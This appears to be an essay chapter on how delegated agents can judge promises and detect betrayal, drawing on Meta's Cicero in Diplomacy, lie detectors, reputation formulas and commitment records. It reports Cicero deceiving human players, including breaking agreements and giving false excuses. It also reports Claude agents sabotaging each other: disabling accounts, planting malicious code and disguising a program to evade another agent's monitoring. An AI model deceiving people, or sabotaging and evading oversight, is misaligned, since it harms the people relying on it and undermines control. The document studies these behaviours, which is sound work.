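To train the language model to write messages from intents, the researchers needed to know what orders each human message implied. They built another model to infer these orders, and trained it on data from which they had removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. They judged that a turn probably contained a lie if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would have been a likely message on the following turn. Two expert players then checked Cicero's messages in 126 situations and found that 93% were consistent with its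 plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

Several filters then checked each message. A set of 16 classifiers blocked about half of all messages during the games as nonsense. Another filter rejected messages that would make Cicero's intended orders look less likely to a reader. In tests, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan but also removed 24% of the others.

A third filter dealt with messages that were honest but unwise, such as warning a neighbour of an attack on it. When the choice of message mattered enough, Cicero wrote eight versions, estimated how each would change the recipient's orders, and discarded the three worst for Cicero.

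Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message. When the turn ended, it played its most recent plan, regardless of what it had told people earlier.

### The 40 games

Meta's Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The people did not know they were playing with a program. Each turn allowed five minutes for negotiation. Players could not see each other's usernames during a game, so nobody could hold a grudge against Cicero from an earlier game.

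The games stopped after the game year 1908. A player who won outright took all the points. Otherwise, the players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held. This rewards being well ahead. If five survivors hold 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader has 35% of the centres but gets 52% of the points.

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with an even share of 14.3% among seven players. The other six players split the rest, which gave them the 12.4% average that Bakhtin and colleagues use when they say Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Because that average falls as Cicero's score rises, Cicero's ranking is a better measure of its strength. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and was in the top 10% of those who played more than one.

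Conversation changed Cicero's orders. Brown and colleagues compared its final orders each turn with those it would have given before anyone spoke. They counted how often Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported player made that move. Talking raised the count from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players averaged 3.5, so Cicero coordinated less than they did, though it won more points than most of them.

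### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of its designers, went further and wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the published game transcripts and concluded in *AI Deception* (2023) that Cicero was "an expert liar".

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed this. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that it cannot have been a change of plan, since Cicero approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

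Cicero also broke agreements. It agreed with England to keep an area free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

According to Park and colleagues, an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then to keep it. Cicero's design treated these two requirements very differently.

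Almost nothing in the planner held Cicero to an earlier promise. The closest thing was the small bonus for orders that fitted its conversations. Cicero chose the orders a that maximised

u_i(a, π_−i) + 0.003 · log τ_i(a).

Suppose Cicero has promised not to attack England, and people who have said the same things are 100 times more likely to hold back than to attack. The second term then lowers the value of attacking, relative to holding back, by 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. That is 1.4 percentage points of the final score, roughly a tenth of an even share. Cicero would still attack if the expected gain were larger. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the term is small and say it made Cicero choose the consistent move when several moves had similar value.

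The term measures how people behave after similar conversations, not whether they keep their promises. Some of those people break their promises, so the term hardly discourages betrayal in positions where it is common.

Cicero also ignored most of the harm from losing another player's trust. Its scoring model used the board and recent orders but no messages, so it could detect an attack but could not distinguish an attack on an enemy from one on a player who had relied on Cicero's word. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not consider how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

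Park and colleagues are right about promise-keeping. The phrase "never intentionally backstab" is misleading for a program that would knowingly attack a partner for a modest gain. The planner had access to the conversation containing the promise but gave it very little weight.

The designers have a better case that Cicero was sincere, at least about its orders for the current turn. They had the planner choose a single set of orders before the language model wrote anything, so that the messages would match the moves. Cicero had no step that searched for useful lies. Some false messages got through because the language model's messages sometimes departed from the planned orders and the filter missed about a third of the contradictions.

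Cicero's promises about later turns are harder to call sincere, because its planner worked out moves only for the current turn. The intent also included a guess at what a human player would do in the next round of moves, but nothing after that. When Cicero offered a long alliance, it had no plan to either keep or break it.

This makes the North Sea case difficult to judge. Cicero's promise to England was conditional, but an intent could only list orders, not express a condition. In the league games, Cicero also ran each conversation on a separate machine, which restarted a message only when the partner in that conversation wrote. A message to England could therefore be based on a plan that the talks with Germany had already changed. Or the message may have contradicted the plan, and the filter may have missed it. The transcript is not enough to tell which happened, because that requires the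 intent Cicero held when it wrote each message.

I would not expect this to comfort the player of England, who was misled in any case.

Park and colleagues define deception by its effects, as regularly creating false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Cicero's intent matters less under this definition. If deception instead requires the sender to believe the message is false, Cicero's design gives little support for the word "premeditated".

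Cicero could also mislead people without making a false promise. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the Cicero team, explains in *AI Finds A Way* that it often stopped messaging a player once it had decided to act against them, because its filter rejected every honest message as harmful to its plans. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised and claimed not to have seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra says this false excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it twice on the same person.

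Cicero's honesty check covered only planned orders, so no filter compared its excuses with the facts. This gap also explains what Park and colleagues call a bald-faced lie. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Its language model had learned from what people wrote about their own lives. Brown and colleagues had tried to prevent such messages by blocking about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet".

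Moves can mislead players, just as messages can. Meta's Diplodocus, also from 2022, played the game without messages. In one game against Zijlstra, it repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer to work together and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately attacked him.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's success depended on communication. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, only three powers could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary Cicero messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games.

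The content of the messages made almost no difference. The best kind of message gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres.

Copies of Cicero may be unusually hard to influence. Brown and colleagues found that sending about four times as many messages raised Cicero's score from 32% to 50% against six programs that imitated people, but only from 14.3% to 15.7% against six copies of Cicero. Messages still helped against copies, since a Cicero that neither sent messages nor took account of any scored 10.5%. The programs that imitated people were too easy to influence, because they had learned that players who write a lot of friendly messages tend to be friends. Human opponents probably fall somewhere in between.

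Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between people and the program Cicero, and the people knew they would face a program. Cicero won 20 of the games, which the researchers take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But each game had only two to four human players, and Cicero filled the other seats. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Its 20 wins are still clearly better than that, and it ended with more supply centres on average than people who played the same power.

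To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation. An attempt succeeded if the recipient had not planned a suggested move but then made it. People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, with these success rates:

| Sender | Persuading a human | Persuading Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
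| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Cicero was harder to persuade than people were, which is consistent with a planner that checks every proposal against its own interests.

To find broken commitments, the researchers used software that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the final orders. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Most messages promised nothing, so these percentages can't be used to work out how often players kept their promises. Only about half of the flagged messages contained a broken commitment, and the software missed about 30% of the messages that did.

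The comparison suggests that Cicero was fairly reliable about its orders for the current turn, as its designers had intended. It does not settle the dispute with Park and colleagues, because the software could not detect betrayal of a general alliance and usually missed promises that emerged over a long conversation.

People trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at spotting lies, since senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies. By their own account, they also told more lies to Cicero (273) than to other people (45). They sent Cicero more messages, but they still lied to it at more than twice the rate.

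### What carries over to other agents

Cicero's most useful idea for a delegated agent is to judge a promise by both its words and the incentives of whoever makes it. Suppose firm A's agent is in a buying pool with firms B and C, and B writes that it will stay. How likely B is to stay depends on how often firms that write such things do stay, and on what the supplier has offered B to leave. It is also safer for the agent to consider a range of possible characters for B, from loyal to purely calculating, than to assume one.

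In business, the supplier could just as easily send a false note thanking A's agent for agreeing to order alone, hoping that an agent reading the correspondence later would believe it. Checking the claim against A's interests might catch this, and a record of what A had really agreed to would catch it.

An agent should also keep track of who knows what. If A and C have privately agreed to hold out for a better price, the agent should not assume that the supplier knows this when it forecasts the supplier's next offer.

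Other parts of Cicero would be hard to copy. It had a complete list of legal moves, a fixed scoring rule and more than 100,000 earlier games to learn from, and it saw everyone's orders at the end of each turn. A purchasing agent has none of these, and may never find out whether B took the supplier's offer. Ordinary language models now play full Diplomacy without a specialised planner or training on the game, so an agent can do without records of past games, but it then needs some other way to check its forecasts.

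An agent as weakly committed to its promises as Cicero would do more damage outside the game. Cicero played anonymously, and each game ended within two hours, whereas a firm deals with the same partners for years.

In the buying pool, an agent built like Cicero could sincerely tell C on Monday that A was staying, and on Tuesday accept the supplier's offer of 31 to leave. To prevent this, the agent has to factor the promise into its decisions, either as a fixed limit or as a penalty large enough to matter. The principal should set that penalty in the mandate, because C will blame the principal.

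## Updating trust when a partner may change sides

Unlike Cicero, a purchasing agent can keep a record of how its partners have behaved and learn from it.

### Counting kept and broken promises

The simplest way to estimate a partner's reliability is to count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a rating for online marketplaces, where strangers trade and a lawsuit often costs more than the sale is worth. Applied to promises, it estimates the chance that a partner will keep the next one as

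(kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2).

The extra numbers act as one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one. They give a partner with no record a score of 0.5 and keep a short record from producing a score close to certainty. A partner that has kept its only promise scores 0.67, while one that has kept 20 out of 20 scores 0.95. The method is named after the beta distribution, whose average the formula gives. That distribution describes how likely each possible value of an unknown probability is after a number of successes and failures.

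Jøsang and Ismail give older evidence less weight because partners change. Before adding each new result, the agent multiplies both of its running totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.7, the previous promise counts as 0.7 of a promise, the one before it as 0.49, and so on.

Suppose firm B keeps ten promises to firm A and then breaks three:

| B's record | Estimate without forgetting | Estimate with a factor of 0.7 |
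|---|---|---|
| Ten kept | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Then one broken | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Then two broken | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Then three broken | 0.73 | 0.40 |

With forgetting, A's agent's estimate of the probability that B will keep its next promise drops below one half after the second breach in a row, whereas without forgetting the agent would still expect B to keep its next promise after three.

A drawback of forgetting is that a single accident counts for more. If B misses one deadline because a lorry broke down, the agent's estimate of B falls by 0.07 without forgetting and by 0.19 with it. Forgetting also limits how sure the agent can become of any partner. At a factor of 0.7, even a thousand kept promises cannot raise the estimate above 0.81, because old promises lose weight as fast as new ones add it. The right factor depends on how quickly the partner is likely to change. A's agent might use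 a long memory for a firm that has had the same manager for years and a short one after a takeover.

A's agent may also hear about B from C. Jøsang and Ismail weight such a report by the reporter's record with A. If C has kept five promises to A and broken none, C's report that B kept a promise counts as about 0.6 of a kept promise that A saw for itself. If A has no experience of C, the report has no weight. This protects A from false reports by strangers, but a firm that always delivers on time may still lie about a competitor, so it would be safer to rate C's deliveries and C's reports separately.

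An agent can also compare reports with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether Claude models do this without being told that a source might be unreliable. A model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported overlapping parts of the truth, but one of them lied at a fixed rate, so its reports eventually contradicted the honest ones. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

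### What the partner would gain today

Three men once tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can use to commit one big fraud. They suggest giving more weight to feedback from larger deals, so that nobody can build a good reputation on trivial ones.

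Weighting deals by size helps only partly, because a strategic partner keeps its word until it would gain more by breaking it, whatever the size of the deal. Suppose A's agent thinks B is equally likely to be a loyal firm or a calculating one. A loyal firm keeps 95% of its promises whatever the supplier offers it. A calculating firm also keeps 95% when it has no better offer, but only 10% when it has one.

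B has kept ten promises, all before the supplier began making private offers. Both kinds of firm would have kept them equally often, so the agent can't learn from them which kind B is. If the supplier now makes B a better offer, the chance that B stays is the average of the two kinds' chances of staying, 95% and 10%, or about 53%. An estimate based on the count of past promises would be 92%.

If B kept a single promise despite a better offer, that would be much stronger evidence of loyalty. A loyal firm does so 95% of the time and a calculating one 10%, so the odds that B is loyal would rise from 1:1 to 9.5:1. The chance that B resists the next such offer would rise to 87%.

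An agent should therefore record whether a partner kept each promise and what the partner stood to gain by breaking it. It also needs to estimate what the partner would gain by breaking a promise now. In the buying pool, the supplier's offer of 31 gives B an immediate gain of only 1, and B may lose more than that if A and C refuse to deal with it afterwards. A's agent will often not know about the offer, but it can watch for events that make leaving more attractive, such as a full warehouse at B or a contract about to end.

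### Learning what kind of partner it is

The calculation with two kinds of firm is a simple case of Bayesian learning. The agent assigns a probability to each type a partner might be and revises these probabilities after each observation. *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) applies this method to parties that repeatedly form teams.

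One example is a group of plumbers, electricians and carpenters who build houses together. A carpenter may be highly skilled or fairly incompetent, and the others cannot be sure which. When a house sells for a high price, the plumber becomes more confident in both the electrician and the carpenter she worked with, although the price alone does not show which of them deserves the credit. She uses her new beliefs to decide whom to work with next and how large a share to accept. These beliefs remain useful when the next project is a different kind of building.

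Working with a new partner shows an agent how much that partner is worth. Suppose A's agent knows that C is worth 30 a round as a partner, while a newcomer, D, is equally likely to be worth 40 or 10. For a single round, C is the better choice because D is worth only 25 on average. Over five rounds, A does better to try D once and then stay with whichever is better, provided C will take A back. That plan is worth 165 on average, compared with 150 for staying with C. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier include the value of such information in every choice of partner. An exact solution takes too much computation, so they developed several approximations, one of which did consistently well in their experiments.

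The types in this model are abilities, and the model leaves out strategic behaviour during bargaining; both simplifications matter when the agent wants to learn about loyalty. A disloyal partner can easily keep ten promises to win trust, whereas an incompetent carpenter cannot build ten good houses to win the plumber's. An agent can treat loyalty as a type, as in the example of the two kinds of firm, but then it learns only from occasions when a disloyal partner would have acted differently. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier point out that one could in theory model the whole process as a game in which all the parties take account of each other's learning, but they consider it practically infeasible to solve.

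### Guessing at relations the agent cannot see

A's agent knows how A stands with B and with the supplier, but it cannot watch B and the supplier deal with each other. It can guess how they stand using structural balance theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider in the 1940s. Each of the three relations in a triangle of parties counts as +1 if it is friendly and −1 if it is hostile. The triangle is balanced if the product of the three is positive, which happens when all three parties are friends or when two friends share an enemy.

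Structural balance theory predicts that networks move towards balance over time. *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations* (2020) examines this prediction for relations between states. An agent that knows two of the relationships among three parties can use the theory to predict the third. A friend's enemy tends to become an enemy, and an enemy's enemy tends to become a friend. In Diplomacy, a player who has just allied with Austria against Turkey should expect trouble from Turkey, even if Turkey has not attacked yet.

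*What is the enemy of my enemy?*, which covers international relations from 1816 to 2001, finds that countries with a common enemy fight each other more often than countries picked at random. Realists expect the opposite, because they think states ally against common enemies. A likely reason for the finding is that most random pairs, such as two small countries on different continents, have too little contact to fight about anything. Among countries that do interact, those with a common enemy are less likely to fight each other and more likely to become allies. The realist rule is therefore a poor guide to parties that may have nothing to do with each other.

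It also does not predict how an unbalanced triangle will change. Suppose A is on good terms with B and on bad terms with the supplier, while B and the supplier get along well. Balance would return if B fell out with either the supplier or A, or if A made peace with the supplier. A's agent needs to know which of these will happen, so it has to return to what each party would gain.

A single plus or minus is too crude for most business relations. B wants the supplier to charge less, but also to stay in business and deliver on time. A party can also keep a triangle unbalanced on purpose. In the conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues studied, Yellow was allied with both Blue and Green when it persuaded Blue to attack Green. If Blue had reasoned from balance, it would have concluded that its friend Yellow must be Green's enemy. The rule works best as a first guess, before the agent has seen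 how the two parties treat each other.

### Warning signs in friendly messages

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of coming betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online Diplomacy games. They counted two players as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other's units over at least three seasons (the game's turns). A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts. The researchers matched each betrayal with a similar friendship that lasted, and used only messages sent while both players still seemed friendly.

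Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships. They were also slightly more polite than their victims and used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter". But in the last season before the betrayal, betrayers became less polite and victims became more polite. Greater politeness can therefore be a sign of either the betrayer or the victim, depending on how close the betrayal is.

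These signs are too weak to act on. A program that used them to distinguish friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for chance. The program also predicted the timing of betrayals poorly, scoring 0.31 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the program identifies). About 14% of the seasons in this test came immediately before a betrayal, so a program that gave a warning every season would have scored about 0.25.

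Niculae and colleagues note that the program did better than the victims, who had not seen the betrayal coming. This is largely a result of how the researchers chose their cases. A player who expected an attack would have stopped helping the attacker, and the case would not have counted as a betrayal.

The length of a friendship helped predict whether it would end, even without any analysis of the messages. Friendships that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for pairs that had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Friendships also turned into hostilities about five times as often as hostilities turned into friendships, so an agent in a game like this should expect a break more readily than a reconciliation.

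All of these messages came from people, who may accidentally reveal that they are about to betray a friend. A language model can write to a friend and to a target in the same cheerful tone, so an agent that deals with other agents should probably expect such cues to be even less useful.

### Comparing an offer with the lie it might be

In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published twelve Diplomacy games in which the players had marked whether each of their messages contained a lie, which makes lying easier to study. Of the 17,289 messages, 842 (about 5%) contained a lie. Peskov and colleagues also built a lie detector that used both the conversation and the state of the game. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025), Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues describe its performance as close to that of people, who are poor at detecting lies in this game.

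Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used the same games to test a detector that looks at what would follow if an offer were false. It works on messages in which one player asks another for a specific move. Software first extracts the move that the sender j wants from the recipient i, written â_i, and the move that the sender promises in return, written â_j. The moves they would otherwise make are a_i and a_j. Cicero's scoring model then estimates how well each player would do, u_i and u_j, and the detector calculates three differences:

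- bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), the recipient's gain from following the proposal if the sender keeps its word
- switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), the recipient's loss if it follows the proposal and the sender breaks its word
- edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), the sender's gain from having the recipient follow the proposal while the sender does something else

Suppose B has left the buying pool, and the supplier offers A and C a discount of 31 each for ordering alone. C asks A to refuse and order jointly, promising A 40 of the 60 they would save. The bait is 9, because A would save 40 instead of 31. The switch is 40, because A would save nothing instead of the promised 40 if it refused the supplier and C then ordered alone. The edge is zero if C gets its 31 whatever A does, but it is 5 if the supplier has secretly promised C an extra 5 for talking A into refusing.

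A's agent should also calculate how much C would gain by breaking its promise, since none of these figures measures that. C would save 31 on its own but only 20 under the deal it has proposed, so it would gain 11 by breaking its promise, which is the clearest sign that the offer is too good to be true.

The detector feeds bait, switch and edge into a small neural network together with the message's wording. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. They compared it with Peskov and colleagues' detector and with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Llama received the message, the board position and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. In one version, it directly classified the message as deceptive or not. In the other, a message counted as deceptive if at least half of the promised orders differed from Cicero's prediction.

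| Detector | Alarms that were right | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bait, switch and edge, with wording | 95% | 24% |
| Peskov and colleagues' detector | 26% | 17% |
| Llama, comparing promised and predicted orders | 15% | 7% |
| Llama, judging directly | 10% | 55% |

If 5% of a partner's messages are lies, then at the rates in this test, an alarm from the new detector would raise the probability that a message is a lie from 5% to about 92%. An alarm from Llama's direct judgment would raise it only to 6%, because Llama flagged almost half of all messages, true or false. If the new detector raises no alarm, the probability falls only from 5% to 4%.

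The 92% is probably too high, because it rests on just 20 alarms, of which 19 were right. When Wongkamjan and colleagues ran the detector on messages from Meta's much larger collection of games, 73% of its alarms were right. People judged those alarms by comparing what the sender had promised with the orders the sender then gave, which counts every broken promise as deception, even one that was sincere when made.

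In the smaller test, the one false alarm was a message from Germany promising not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking this promise, but kept it. The detector measures the opportunity to profit from a lie, which an honest partner may have too. It also works only on specific proposals, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed didn't contain one.

A purchasing agent has no scoring model like Cicero's, so it would also have to guess the sender's side of the calculation. If the supplier's extra 5 for C is secret, A's agent will estimate the edge as zero.

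### Finding agreements in conversations

An agent has to notice an agreement before it can judge whether its partner will keep it. People often agree without saying so, and they change their minds halfway through a conversation. Kulkarni and colleagues tried to recover the agreements between pairs of Diplomacy players from their private messages, taking the position of an outside observer who could read everything.

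Their program uses Cicero's model for predicting orders from conversation. It compares a unit's likely orders before and after two players talk. If a fleet's move to a certain sea becomes much more likely, the players may have agreed on it. The shift could also come from unrelated remarks, so the program considers only moves involving places that GPT-4o identifies in the conversation.

The researchers labelled five games by hand and found an agreement in only 2.6% of the cases they checked. Combining GPT-4o with the prediction model gave an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o alone and 0.44 for the prediction model alone. The combined method found 48% of the real agreements, and 63% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better, but missing about half of the agreements would be a serious failing in an agent that has to keep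 its principal's promises.

The program then found 11,008 apparent agreements in the other games, and the players carried out 8,344 of them, or 76%. This figure is not a reliable measure of how often players keep their agreements, because many of the detections were probably false and the program looks for moves that have become likely, which players tend to make whether or not they agreed to them.

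Kulkarni and colleagues scored each agreement to predict whether it would last. For each player, they multiplied the agreement's value to that player by the player's estimate, based on the two players' conversation and the position, of how likely the other was to keep it. They then multiplied the two results, so an agreement scores well only if it is good for both players and each has reason to think the other will keep it.

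The researchers compared each agreement with alternatives that gave the same units different orders. The actual agreement had the highest score 74% of the time when the players kept it and 26% when they broke it. A ranking based on game value alone did not separate the two groups, averaging 0.36 for kept agreements and 0.37 for broken ones. This supports Cicero's approach of judging a promise by words and incentives together, although a delegated agent can usually apply it only to its own conversations.

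### Mistaking conflicting instructions for hostility

An agent that looks hard for enemies may wrongly conclude that it has some. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one server program, each in a different programming language. They worked on the same machine, and at first none of them knew about the others. The three assignments could not all succeed, but no agent had instructions to obstruct another.

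All of the models tested quickly assumed the others were interfering on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

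Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. The agents did not always behave well before reaching a truce. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access.

The agents that made peace had realised that the others were following conflicting instructions. Many left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. When it won, the others gave up their assignments under a deal the agents had negotiated themselves.

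An agent that finds its work reversed cannot tell from this alone whether another party is hostile or has a conflicting task. Retaliation makes it harder to find out, because the other agent then faces real sabotage and has good reason to fight back, which looks like proof that the first suspicion was right. Asking the other agent what it is trying to do takes little effort and may settle the question before anyone does damage.

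The same confusion could distort a count of kept and broken promises. If B places a large order and the supplier runs out of parts for A, B has harmed A but may not have broken a promise. A's agent should record a breach only if there was a commitment.

Agents also fail by trusting too little, so more suspicion is not a general remedy. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined, pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that responded to lies by distrusting everyone would do even worse at this task, so it needs to estimate each source's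 trustworthiness separately.

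## Recording who has promised what to whom

An agent can count kept and broken promises only if it knows exactly what each party promised. Long before language models existed, computer scientists worked out how to record such promises for trading programs built by companies that had no reason to trust each other.

### The parts of a record

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to make p true. G is the group in which they deal with each other, such as a buying pool. The group's rules govern the commitment, and the group settles disputes about it.

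*Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) leaves out the group and adds what a program needs to track a promise over time. Its record has an identifier, a current state, the period in which the debtor must act, and any condition that must come true first. It also separates things that must happen once during the period, such as placing an order, from things that must stay true throughout it, such as holding a price.

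In both schemes, whether the debtor kept its promise depends on what happened, not on what anyone intended. This suits rivals because A's agent cannot inspect C's intentions but can see whether C's order arrived. It also forces the parties to word their promises precisely, since a promise to deliver sound parts is different from a promise to deliver parts that B's inspectors accept.

The record should also state what releases the debtor, and the two schemes differ on this. Singh lets the debtor cancel if the group's rules allow it, and lets the creditor or the group release the debtor. He considers the terms for revoking a promise as important as the terms for satisfying it. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel a promise once the debtor has made it. Their stricter rule is the safer default for a delegated agent, which could otherwise cancel any promise that had become inconvenient.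 Parties that want to allow withdrawal, for example on two weeks' notice, can agree on the terms at the start and record them with the promise.

### From proposal to outcome

Suppose C's agent offers A a deal on 1 February. C will order 500 units through the joint contract by 20 February if A agrees to order 500 by 1 March once C has ordered. Fornara and Colombetti's scheme records this proposal as two entries. The first is C's promise, which depends on A agreeing. The second is C's request to A, which they call a precommitment because A owes nothing until it accepts. A precommitment has a time limit, so A cannot accept a forgotten offer months later.

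| Event | What C owes A | What A owes C |
|---|---|---|
| C makes the proposal | Conditional on A's acceptance | Proposed |
| A accepts | Due by 20 February | Conditional on C's order |
| C orders on time | Kept | Due by 1 March |
| A orders on time | Kept | Kept |

If A rejects the proposal, both entries end. If A accepts and C then misses its date, C has broken its promise and A's promise lapses, because its condition can no longer be met. A program can make these changes from the dates and the orders, without relying on a language model's memory of the conversation.

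C's promise depends on A making a promise, whereas A's depends on C placing an order. The choice between requiring a promise and requiring an action can decide whether a deal happens. In the earlier example of three honest firms that never signed, A was waiting for C's signature, C for B's and B for A's. A program could find this loop by following the conditions from entry to entry. A could then break it by relying on C's existing promise to sign instead of waiting for the signature. A would sign first, then B, then C. The drawback is that A has to commit itself before the others do.

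### Passing a promise on

Singh allows a commitment's debtor or creditor to change. If A has promised to collect the pool's parts, it can delegate the job to a haulier, who becomes the new debtor. If C sells the factory that uses the parts, it can assign its right to delivery to the factory's new owner, who becomes the new creditor.

Delegating a promise can leave it unclear who is responsible if it is broken. Singh's later lecture notes, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), keep the original debtor ultimately responsible, so B could still complain to A if the haulier never came. Günay and Yolum's *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems* treats delegation as ending the old promise and creating an identical one with a new debtor, which would leave B with a claim against the haulier alone. The parties need to agree on which rule applies before A hands over the job.

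Fornara and Colombetti write that "one cannot directly commit somebody else", at least without authority over them. A request only gives the other party something to accept or reject. If B's agent tells A's agent that C will order 500 units, C is therefore under no obligation to A. Fornara and Colombetti treat the statement as B's commitment that it is true, so A's agent can hold B to it. To hold C to the order, A's agent needs a commitment from C.

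A delegated agent has authority to make promises on its principal's behalf, within its mandate, so the record should name A as the debtor, not A's agent. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm still owes what it promised after it restarts its agent or changes the model. Whether the law would hold A to the promise is a separate question.

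### Checking a new promise against the old ones

Suppose A has accepted C's proposal, and A's agent has these entries on 5 February:

| Entry | Debtor → creditor | Action | Condition | Period | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | Hold no talks with the supplier without B | B is in the pool | Until 1 March | In force |
| 2 | C → A | Order 500 units through the joint contract | A has accepted (met) | By 20 February | Due |
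| 3 | A → C | Order 500 units through the joint contract | C has ordered 500 | By 1 March | Conditional |

In each case, only the creditor can release the debtor early.

The supplier now increases its discount for pairs, so A and C could each save 36 without B instead of 30 with B. C asks A to promise to get a price from the supplier by 15 February for an order by A and C alone.

Günay and Yolum give a test for this situation. Take two promises by the same debtor, one to bring about u if w holds and the other to bring about u′ if w′ holds. They conflict if both of these are true:

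- The conditions can hold together, meaning that there is no statement q for which w → q and w′ → ¬q.
- The outcomes cannot hold together, meaning that there is some statement p for which u → p and u′ → ¬p.

To keep the promise that C wants, A would have to hold talks with the supplier without B, since A cannot obtain a price for two firms without discussing it with the supplier. In entry 1, A promised not to hold such talks, so A cannot keep both promises. C's request has no condition, so both promises could apply while B is in the pool. A's agent has found the conflict before promising C anything.

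The definition contains no dates, so the agent has to compare the dates separately. C's deadline of 15 February falls while entry 1 is still in force, so A cannot wait for that entry to expire. If the deadline were 15 March, A could open talks on 2 March and keep both promises.

Changing a condition can also remove a conflict. In Günay and Yolum's example, a conference reviewer must review every paper assigned to them but no paper by a colleague. The two duties stop conflicting if the first covers only papers that aren't by colleagues. Similarly, A's agent could promise C a two-firm order that applies only if B leaves the pool. It could also ask B for a release, or turn C down.

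The test depends on somebody supplying the link between a two-firm price and separate talks. Günay and Yolum assume that all the agents share a set of definitions that includes such links, which rival firms usually won't have. A language model would probably identify this link. But if C offered to do all the talking, A would hold no talks itself, and the test would find no conflict with the wording of entry 1, although B would surely feel betrayed. It would help to record why B wanted the promise as well as what A agreed to do.

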